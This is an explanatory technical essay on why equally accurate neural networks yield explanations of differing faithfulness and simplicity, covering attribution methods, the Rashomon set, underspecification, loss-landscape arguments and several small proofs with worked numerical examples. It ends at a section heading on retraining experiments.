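# Why equally accurate neural networks differ in how well they can be explained, and what the non-convex loss landscape has to do with it

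## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers usually compare trained networks by accuracy, the share of unseen examples for which the output is right. Accuracy doesn't show how a network reaches its outputs, so people who want to know apply a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation. Some networks are much easier to explain this way than others that are equally accurate. A common argument is that the difference comes from the "non-convex loss landscape", the uneven terrain that training has to search for good weights.

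Suppose two networks predict whether a patient in intensive care will need a ventilator, and each is right about 90 patients in 100. An analyst fits a decision tree to each network's outputs. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, here about the patient's measurements, in which every branch ends in a prediction. For network A, a tree of five nodes (two questions and three predictions) agrees with the network on nearly every patient, but network B requires a tree of several hundred nodes for the same agreement. A doctor can keep the whole small tree in mind and notice if it relies on something absurd, which nobody can do with the large one.

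The case is invented, but Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) used the same procedure in *Beyond Sparsity*, fitting decision trees to networks trained on intensive-care records. They measured how well each tree matched its network by fidelity, the percentage of test examples on which the two agree. They measured each tree's size by the number of questions between the top of the tree and a prediction, averaged over the examples, because a person following the tree by hand has to answer those questions.

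Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and fidelity is one way to measure it. From here on, explainability means how faithfully and simply a stated method recovers what a given trained model does.

### Methods of explanation

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on one output. The simplest score is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. For the output $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradients are 3 and 1. Gradients can mislead because they only describe how the function behaves very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient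 is zero, even though the output depends entirely on $x$.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the integral is one half and the factor in front is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

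*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory. The method starts with the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, so a feature with weight 3 that lies 2 above its average has a SHAP value of 6.

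Two established attribution methods can explain the same function differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Comparisons of two networks' explanations therefore have to use the same method for both, because otherwise some of the differences may come from the methods rather than the networks.

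A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a network's outputs, like the trees above. It can cover all inputs or only the neighbourhood of one. LIME, a widely used method of the local sort, fits a linear model around a single input. Near $x = 1$, for instance, the line $2x - 1$ imitates $x^2$ and is off by only 0.01 at $x = 1.1$. To score a local surrogate $g$ of a model $f$, Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use its expected squared error over a neighbourhood $N_x$ of the input:

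$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\right]$$

Lower scores are better. The same paper illustrates why claims about explainability need to name the explanation method. Small decision trees, which a person can follow by hand, are hard to explain with LIME because their output changes in steps and LIME approximates it with a linear model. A linear model with very large coefficients is easy to explain with LIME, even though it is steep everywhere.

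Other methods, such as token decoding, look inside the network. Token decoding works on transformers, which process their input as a row of vectors called tokens. In an image classifier, each token begins as one patch of the picture. An extra "class token" gathers information from the patches, and in most such classifiers the output layer takes only that token's final state as input. Token decoding applies the output layer to the patch tokens too, to find out which class each patch would favour. The technique comes from language models, where it is called Logit Lens. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) point out in *The Explainability Illusion* that, in a photograph of an elephant, people expect the patches on the elephant to score higher for "elephant" than the background does. They call the result aligned when this happens, inverted when the background scores higher, and unexplainable when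 the two score about the same.

Researchers can also interpret single neurons by noting which inputs activate each one. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one kind of input, such as wheels, and polysemantic if it responds to several, such as wheels, cats' faces and printed text. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) observe in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that polysemantic neurons are much harder to characterise because they can serve several functions in the network at once.

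### The loss landscape

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the right answer. With the data held fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. If there were just two weights, each pair of values would be a point on a map, and the loss would be the height of the ground there. Real networks have millions of weights or more, but the term "loss landscape" comes from this picture. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts at a random point and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

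A loss $L$ is convex if, for any two weight settings $u$ and $v$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$L(tu + (1-t)v) \le t\,L(u) + (1-t)\,L(v).$$

A convex loss landscape is a single bowl, possibly with a flat floor, and all its minima are equally low. The loss of a neural network is generally non-convex, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, $f(x) = abx$, and its task is to return the input unchanged. The squared error at $x = 1$ is $(ab - 1)^2$. Both $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ solve the task perfectly, but halfway between them, at $a = b = 0$, the error is 1. Training that starts with both weights positive ends in a different valley from training that starts with both negative. A basin is the region from which training descends to the same connected set of low-loss solutions.

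*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares the many minima of a non-convex loss to separate craters, and adds that different training settings can lead to different ones. The minima are less separate than this comparison suggests, because researchers have found curved low-loss paths between them, a property called mode connectivity.

Where a training run ends up depends partly on chance. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) studies three of these elements: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Changing only the seed typically produces different weights but nearly the same accuracy.

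### The Rashomon set

The name for a collection of equally good models comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, take over a definition from the statisticians Fisher, Rudin and Dominici:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \ell(f) - \ell(f_0) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

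Here $\ell(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ over all possible data, $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $f_0$ is a reference model, normally the best one available, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers estimate it from a held-out sample. The members of the set are functions, while the points of a loss landscape are weight settings, so the toy's two solutions, $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$, are two points in the landscape but one member of the set.

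Equally accurate networks can have different losses. On a two-way choice, a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 and one that always gives it 0.6 are both perfectly accurate, but their losses are about 0.01 and 0.51. Studies often blur the distinction between accuracy and loss. In their work on predicting a car's actions, Spieker and colleagues define the set of models by loss, but then admit every model that reaches at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their tree-based models and 32 of their 116 neural networks qualified. A set chosen this way can contain networks with quite different losses, which matters for an argument about minima that are supposed to be equally deep.

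### The premises and their sources

The argument runs as follows.

1. Accuracy constrains a network's outputs on the test data. It does not fix the computation that produces them.
2. Many weight settings of one network reach about the same accuracy.
3. Because the loss is non-convex, runs with different seeds or settings end at different ones.
4. Some of these solutions suit a given explanation method better than others.

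If all this is right, how explainable a network is depends partly on chance in its training run. It is also reasonable to hope that better-directed training would produce a more explainable network of the same accuracy.

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) supplied much of the first half. His easiest example uses linear regression rather than a neural network. Suppose there are 30 variables and one wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 combinations, and generally many have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman writes out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important". He also reports training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new initial weights for each run. He found 32 distinct minima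 with about equal test error, each of which "gave a different picture". He describes this in two sentences and does not explain how he told the minima apart. The result is anecdotal evidence, but it already contains premises 2 and 3.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) later stated the first premise more generally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. If the procedure selects only for that performance, it will return an arbitrary one of them, even where a better-behaved one exists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation therefore describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set.

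Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity were in conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests of many trees an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the result afterwards. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, treats Breiman's own observation that good models are abundant as a key tool for showing that the conflict is not real. The reasoning is that a large enough set of good models is likely to include a simple one, though whether it does in a particular case depends on the data and the class of models.

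Wu and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. In their 2017 paper, they start from the textbook observation that deep networks often have several optima of similar accuracy, and infer that one might hope to find more interpretable models among them. In the longer version, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues write of finding "'more interpretable' minima with equal predictive accuracy". They chose not to rely on post-hoc methods because ordinary training gives a network no incentive to be simple, so reducing a trained network to a small decision tree is "somewhat ill-posed" and tends to oversimplify. Instead, they penalised networks during training for needing large trees to approximate them.

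The 2019 paper presents this only as a hope. It concedes that in many domains there may be no optimum that is both accurate and well approximated by a simple tree. Even if there are many minima, they could all be equally opaque.

Premise 4 has some independent support. An early workshop version of the Plumb paper (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) contains a toy model of credit ratings in which an ordinarily trained network has abrupt kinks, so a local linear explanation fits badly and changes from one applicant to the next. A smoother network for the same task is easier to explain. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a model admits useful local explanations at every input only if its decision function is already simple. If so, the limit comes more from the trained model than from the explanation method. None of this shows how often ordinary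 training produces simple functions, or why it sometimes does.

### Three claims that need separate tests

People who use this argument tend to run together claims that call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that equally accurate models differ in the content of their explanations, which is called explanation multiplicity. For example, one loan model relies on income and another on age. A stronger claim is that the models differ in how easily they can be explained, so that a specified method gives a faithful and simple explanation of one but an unfaithful or complicated explanation of another. Breiman's three regressions support only the weakest claim, because they are equally readable short equations in five variables, though their content differs greatly. Plumb and colleagues similarly distinguish training methods that aim to change an explanation's quality from those that aim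 to change its content, for example by stopping a model from using certain features. Comparing explanations across models is enough to establish the weakest claim, but the stronger claim requires a score for how good each explanation is.

The remaining claim, that non-convexity causes the differences, does not follow from the other two. Suppose a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to predict $y$, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are equal in every training example. The loss is convex and depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, so every solution on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the training data perfectly. At (1, 0), the gradient with respect to the inputs puts all the weight on $x_1$, and at (0, 1) it puts all the weight on $x_2$. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the random starting point determines which solution a run reaches. The explanations differ because the data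 are insufficient to determine the weights, even though the loss has no separate valleys. D'Amour and colleagues similarly liken underspecification to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. A retraining experiment in which explanations vary with the seed is therefore equally consistent with non-convexity and with underspecification as the cause.

### Three ways for equally accurate networks to differ

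Two equally accurate networks may give different answers on the same data. For example, two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right about 90 of the same 100 patients can disagree about as many as 20 of them if their mistakes do not overlap. Apicella and colleagues call this disagreement predictive multiplicity.

Two models may also agree on all the data and differ elsewhere. For example, the linear models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical outputs only when $x_1 = x_2$. Even if this holds at every training point, their gradients differ there, because a gradient depends on how the output changes when an input moves off the data. Attributions can therefore differ between two models that ordinary accuracy tests cannot distinguish.

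Finally, two networks can compute exactly the same function in different ways internally, as the toy example does with $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should then be identical, a requirement they call implementation invariance. Gradients and Integrated Gradients meet it, but some other attribution methods, including DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. Token decoding is not designed to meet it, because it reads the network's internals. Schaffer and colleagues construct a small transformer whose weights can be changed so that its token-decoding map goes from aligned to inverted while its output scores stay the same.

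What a study can find therefore depends on its choice of method:

| How the two networks differ | Tree fitted to outputs on the data | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME | Token decoding, single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outputs on the data | can differ | can differ | can differ |
| Same outputs on the data, different elsewhere | same | can differ | can differ |
| Same function, different internals | same | same | can differ |

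The ventilator networks belong in the top row. A fixed tree-fitting procedure returns identical trees if it receives identical outputs on identical patients, so networks A and B must disagree about some of the patients in the data. Each network is right about 90 in 100 patients, but they are not exactly the same patients for both networks.

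## Mathematical results: equal loss does not fix the explanation

For several models small enough to solve by hand, there is a proof that weights with exactly the same loss can have different explanations. The simplest of these models is linear and has a convex loss.

### Two features that are always equal

In data where $x_1$, $x_2$ and the target $y$ are always equal, the linear model from the previous section, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, has a squared error of $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2x^2$ on an example where all three equal $x$. The error is zero for any pair of weights that adds up to 1, such as (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2). Models with these weights give the same output on every input that the data can contain.

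Their attributions differ, at least under some methods. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, SHAP has two versions, which treat features not yet revealed in different ways. The interventional version fills in a missing feature without regard to the known ones. For a linear model, the formula for independent features, $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ with $\mu_i$ as the average, then holds even if the features are correlated. The observational version uses the known features to predict the missing one. Suppose that both features average 0 and that the input to explain is $x_1 = x_2 = 2$, for which every model outputs 2:

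| Weights | Gradient | Interventional SHAP | Observational SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −2) | (3, −2) | (6, −4) | (1, 1) |

Observational SHAP gives the three models the same attributions because knowing either feature reveals the other. Whichever feature comes first receives all the credit, and averaging over the two orders splits it evenly. As a result, $x_2$ gets half the credit even in the model with weights (1, 0), which ignores it. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data, where observational SHAP assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model trained without it. They recommend the interventional version for explaining a particular model and the observational version for learning about the data.

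The loss is convex and all these weights lie on one straight line of minima, so explanation multiplicity doesn't require non-convexity. Training may still produce little multiplicity. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (0.01, −0.02) ends at (0.515, 0.485). A run ends at (3, −2) only if $w_1$ starts 5 above $w_2$. *Direction Matters* (2020) restates the general rule that gradient descent on linear regression ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. With small initial weights, every run gives nearly the same explanation, even though infinitely many other pairs of weights have the same loss. A small penalty on the squared weights would leave a single minimum, close to (0.5, 0.5).

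### Features that are merely interchangeable

Real features are rarely exact copies. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a version that needs only symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of inputs and targets unchanged, and that a network relies more on $x_1$ than on $x_2$. Exchanging the weights that lead out of the two input units produces a second network that relies more on $x_2$. Both networks have the same average loss over the full data distribution, because swapping the features doesn't change that distribution.

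The theorem shows that every lopsided model has a mirror image, but not that lopsided models are among the best. Suppose that $y = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The unique best linear model has weights (1, 1), which make the features look equally important. The weights (1.5, 0.5) add an error of only 0.05, about 1.3% of the variance of $y$, but make $x_1$ look three times as important as $x_2$. The weights (0.5, 1.5) add the same error and reverse the ranking. Both lopsided models belong to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is at least 0.05.

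Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order a pair of features in opposite ways. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for all the models under consideration, and complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other. A complete ranking must put one of the two disputed features first, say $x_1$ above $x_2$. If the ranking is also stable, it uses that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on $x_2$. They checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. An analyst can avoid the conflict by averaging the attributions of many retrained models and reporting a tie, but the average no longer describes any one of them. The proof does not involve the shape of the loss landscape.

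### Agreement on the data and disagreement elsewhere

The duplicate-feature models give the same outputs on the data but different outputs away from it, so their gradients and interventional SHAP values differ. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a similar experiment with known functions. The altered functions matched the original on the data and had a test error of exactly zero, but their interventional Shapley values changed.

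The results so far show only multiplicity, but *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) proposes a score that can also compare explainability. Natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Changing an image along this surface produces another natural image, while changing it at right angles to the surface produces an unnatural one. The score is the length of an attribution's component along the surface, divided by the attribution's full length. In a user study, participants compared two attributions for the same image and picked the higher-scoring one as more structured 315 times, and the other 143 times.

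In the duplicate-feature example, the "surface" is the line $x_1 = x_2$. The gradient (0.5, 0.5) lies along it and scores 1, while (1, 0) scores 0.71 and (3, −2) scores 0.20. On this measure, three models with equal loss differ in explainability as well as in the content of their explanations. A measure that favors explanations with fewer features would instead rank (1, 0) first, because it has only one.

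Perfect accuracy does not guarantee a high score either. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification task and a classifier that makes no test errors on it. The classifier's gradients lie along the data surface for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for more than another 49%. Ordinary gradient-based training can produce this classifier.

### Identical functions with different internals

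A method that looks only at a network's input-output function automatically satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues show how a method that reads the internals can violate it, using a pair of small networks:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

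$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the inner ReLU. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the order makes no difference, and if $x_1$ is below 1, both networks output 0.

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both. DeepLift passes credit backwards through the units in proportion to how far each moves from its baseline value. In $f$, the sum inside the outer ReLU moves from −1 to 1 while the output moves from 0 to 1, so DeepLift halves each contribution and also assigns 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the sum and the output both move from 0 to 1, so DeepLift keeps each contribution in full. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ rises by 2 and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ by 1, the scores are 2 and −1.

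SHAP and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) also satisfy implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). If one of these methods explains two networks differently under the same settings, the networks must compute different functions. A difference in DeepLift scores or token-decoding maps doesn't support that inference.

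Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences undesirable, because training may reach either of two equivalent settings depending on the initial weights. Their view is reasonable if the explanation is meant to account for the network's behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to reconstruct the computation inside a network, so they need different explanations for two mechanisms that compute the same function. However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that many incompatible mechanistic explanations can fit the same behaviour, even when each must also match the network's internal states causally.

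### Shifting every logit

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and convert the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

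If two classes have logits $2x_1$ and 0, the probability of class 1 depends only on $x_1$. At the input (1, 1), this probability is $e^2/(e^2 + 1)$, about 0.88.

| Added to both logits | Logits | Gradient of the class 1 logit | Probability of class 1 at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $2x_1$ and $0$ | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| $5x_2$ | $2x_1 + 5x_2$ and $5x_2$ | (2, 5) | 0.88 |
| $-2x_1$ | $0$ and $-2x_1$ | (0, 0) | 0.88 |

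With $5x_2$ added, $x_2$ looks more important than $x_1$ judged by the gradient, although it has no effect on the probability. With $-2x_1$ added, neither feature seems to matter. These classifiers are linear in their weights and their loss is convex, so the equal-loss solutions again lie along a flat direction rather than in separate valleys.

If the network's output is the probabilities, the three classifiers compute the same function, so their different logit gradients violate implementation invariance. There is no violation if the logits count as the output, because the classifiers then compute different functions. An analyst can avoid the problem by explaining either the difference between the two logits or the probability itself. In every row, the gradient of the difference is (2, 0) and the gradient of the probability at (1, 1) is about (0.21, 0).

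Large networks can also have equal loss but different explanations. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a version of VGG19, a standard image classifier, that was deliberately altered without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for every class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could in principle produce two networks that differ in this way, but it does not report an observed case.

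The shift does not change the gradients of the loss, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that two models can have nearly equal losses at every input and very different loss gradients. Adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss on a one-dimensional input $x$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ and its gradient by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and the gradient by up to 10.

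If logit gradients can be anything, it is unclear why those of ordinary image classifiers often pick out the object. Srinivas and Fleuret call this an open question. They conjecture that the logits also work as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that training unintentionally brings this model close to the real distribution of images. They found that strengthening the match during training improved the gradients and weakening it made them worse, though accuracy fell in both cases. They leave open why ordinary training should produce the match. The reason must lie outside the loss, because the loss is the same for every $g$.

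### One optimal classifier, three kinds of map

The proof closest to explainability concerns token decoding. Schaffer and colleagues first score each patch of an image by applying the output layer to the patch's token and taking the logit for the correct class. The object score $S_{\text{obj}}$ is the average over patches on the object, and the background score $S_{\text{bg}}$ is the average over the rest. The resulting map is aligned if $S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}$, inverted if $S_{\text{obj}} < S_{\text{bg}}$, and unexplainable if the two are about equal. A whole model is aligned if $S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}$ for at least two thirds of images, inverted if this holds for less than one third, and unexplainable in between.

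An "image" in the theorem is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_N$. One position, chosen at random, holds an object, and the others hold normally distributed background noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Class $i$ occurs with probability $\pi_i$, and an object of that class is a normally distributed random number with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The network must classify the object without being given its position.

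**The optimal classifier.** Bayes' rule gives the best possible answer, which is the softmax of the logits

$$\log\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\psi_i(z_n)}\Big) + \beta_i, \qquad \psi_i(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\frac{z}{\sigma}\Big)^2 - \Big(\frac{z-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2\right], \qquad \beta_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The quantity $e^{\psi_i(z)}$ measures the evidence that a position holds an object of class $i$. It is proportional to how many times more likely the value $z$ is for such an object than for background. The classifier adds this evidence over all positions because the object could be at any of them.

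Suppose there are three positions and two equally common classes with means 2 and −2, and every standard deviation is 1. Then $\psi_1(z) = 2z - 2$. The image (2, 0, 0) has an object of class 1 in the first position. The evidence for class 1 is 7.39 at the object and 0.14 at each background position, for a total of 7.66. The total for class 2 is 0.27, so the probability of class 1 is 7.66/(7.66 + 0.27), or about 97%.

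**The transformer.** A single attention block is enough to compute this. The network first turns each number $z_n$ into a token that lists a constant 1 and then the evidence for each class. The class token starts with a 1 followed by zeros. In the attention step, each token receives a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a matrix of weights. Schaffer and colleagues set the weights so that every token counts equally and the step adds $\alpha$ times the sum of all the tokens, where $\alpha$ is a number they are free to choose. Each token also keeps its previous content. Writing $v_i$ for the total evidence for class $i$, the entry for that class is now

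- $\alpha v_i$ in the class token, and
- $e^{\psi_i(z_n)} + \alpha v_i$ in the token of patch $n$.

The output layer divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token, the result is $\log v_i + \beta_i$, which is the optimal logit. It doesn't contain $\alpha$. For a patch, the result is

$$\log\Big(\frac{e^{\psi_i(z_n)}}{\alpha} + v_i\Big) + \beta_i,$$

which does.

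These class 1 values for the image (2, 0, 0) show the effect of $\alpha$. They leave out $\beta_1 = -0.69$, which would lower every logit and score by the same amount.

| $\alpha$ | Class-token logit | Object score | Background score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 4.40 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.71 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 1000 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.001 |
| −1 | 2.04 | −1.31 | 2.02 | −3.33 |

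When $\alpha$ is positive, a patch's own evidence adds to the shared total, and the object scores highest. When $\alpha$ is very large, that evidence is negligible next to the total, so all patches score about the same.

The ranking is inverted at $\alpha = -1$ because the attention step flips the sign of the total but not of each patch's own evidence. It writes the total into every token as −7.66, so the object's patch has −7.66 + 7.39 = −0.27. The output layer reverses the sign to get 0.27 and takes the logarithm, which gives a score of −1.31. A background patch has −7.66 + 0.14 = −7.52, which becomes 7.52 and scores 2.02. The patch with the most evidence for the class therefore gets the lowest score. Values of $\alpha$ between −1 and 0 are excluded because the output layer might have to take the logarithm of a negative number. At −0.5, for example, the object's patch would give 7.66 −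 14.78 = −7.12.

The theorem holds on average over images. It can fail in a single image, because a background position can by chance look more like the object than the object does. For every class that differs from the background, the expected value of $S_{\text{obj}} - S_{\text{bg}}$ is positive if $\alpha > 0$ and negative if $\alpha \le -1$. The proof compares the object with one background position at a time. Swapping their values reverses the sign of the score difference, so the two arrangements would cancel if they were equally likely. But the object more often has the value with more evidence for the class, so the average difference has the sign of $\alpha$. As $|\alpha|$ goes to infinity, the score difference goes to zero in every image.

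The rule for classifying whole models can miss this last case. At $\alpha = 1000$, the object in the example still scores 0.001 higher, so the image counts as aligned even though no one could see the object in the map.

An output layer with a logarithm is unusual, and Schaffer and colleagues check that the logarithm isn't responsible for the result. If they remove it, leaving a standard classifier's linear output layer, the predicted class stays the same and all three regimes remain. The logits still don't depend on $\alpha$, but the probabilities are no longer exactly optimal.

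### What the theorem implies about training

The logits are the same for every permitted $\alpha$, so any loss computed from them is also the same. An inverted map therefore doesn't indicate a worse classifier, and lowering the loss further cannot correct it. A penalty on the squared weights wouldn't correct it either, because the penalty is the same for $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$.

Networks in the same valley can also differ in explainability. In this construction, gradually raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1000 while adjusting the output layer to match keeps the loss at its minimum, but the map fades from clearly aligned to unexplainable. Moving from a positive to a negative $\alpha$ this way is harder, because at zero the class token receives no information about the image. Aligned and inverted solutions might therefore lie in separate valleys, but the theorem doesn't rule out a low-loss path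 between them that also changes the network's other weights.

The theorem also does not show how often training reaches each regime. Schaffer and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and gradient descent may strongly favour some of the available solutions, as in the duplicate-feature example. Only experiments can determine how often each regime occurs. Both the small networks they trained and the released models they surveyed include aligned and inverted cases.

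They list several other limits. The images are one-dimensional and contain a single object that fills one patch, and the network has only one attention block. Each token must have more entries than there are classes, which is often not true of real vision transformers. The most serious limit is that the loss does not depend on the patch tokens the theorem decodes, because the output layer uses only the class token after the single attention block. Training therefore does nothing to make those patch tokens readable. In a deeper network, patch tokens from earlier layers affect the loss through later attention steps. Schaffer and colleagues normally decode these earlier tokens in real classifiers, but they also tried the final-layer patch tokens, which don't affect the loss, and found that these showed the same regime as the rest of the model.

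## Retraining experiments: explanations compared across random seeds

The proofs show that equally good solutions can have different explanations, but not that ordinary training reaches such solutions. Researchers test whether it does by training the same network many times with different random seeds and comparing the explanations.

The experiments keep the training data and the architecture (the number, type and size of the network's layers) fixed and vary only chance elements such as the initial weights. The researchers usually set aside networks that are clearly less accurate than the best one, since a network may have an unusual explanation just because it learned the task badly. They then apply the same explanation method to the same inputs for all the remaining networks. Some studies also leave out any input to which two networks give different answers, because the explanations ought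 to differ if one network labels a picture "cat" and another labels it "dog".

### Measuring agreement

A simple measure of agreement is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ most important features that two explanations have in common. If $I_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest scores in network A's explanation of an input, and $I_k(B)$ is the same for network B, then

$$S_k = \frac{|I_k(A) \cap I_k(B)|}{k}.$$

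Suppose the input has ten features, numbered 1 to 10. Network A's five most important features, in order, are 4, 7, 1, 9 and 2, and network B's are 7, 9, 4, 2 and 6.

| $k$ | Top features in A | Top features in B | Shared | Overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | none | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | 7, 9 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 1 | 7, 9, 4 | 4, 7 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4, 7, 1, 9, 2 | 7, 9, 4, 2, 6 | 4, 7, 9, 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

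The last column is $k/10$, the average overlap of two random rankings. For the top five features, chance would give an overlap of 0.5, so an overlap of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The measure also ignores the order of the features within the top $k$ and the size of their scores.

Some studies instead use the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of distinct features in the two lists that appear in only one of them. The networks' top-three lists contain four distinct features (1, 4, 7 and 9) and share two of them, so the other two give a distance of 50%. The same two explanations can therefore share two thirds of their top features on one measure and differ by half on the other.

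### Initial weights, data order and dropout

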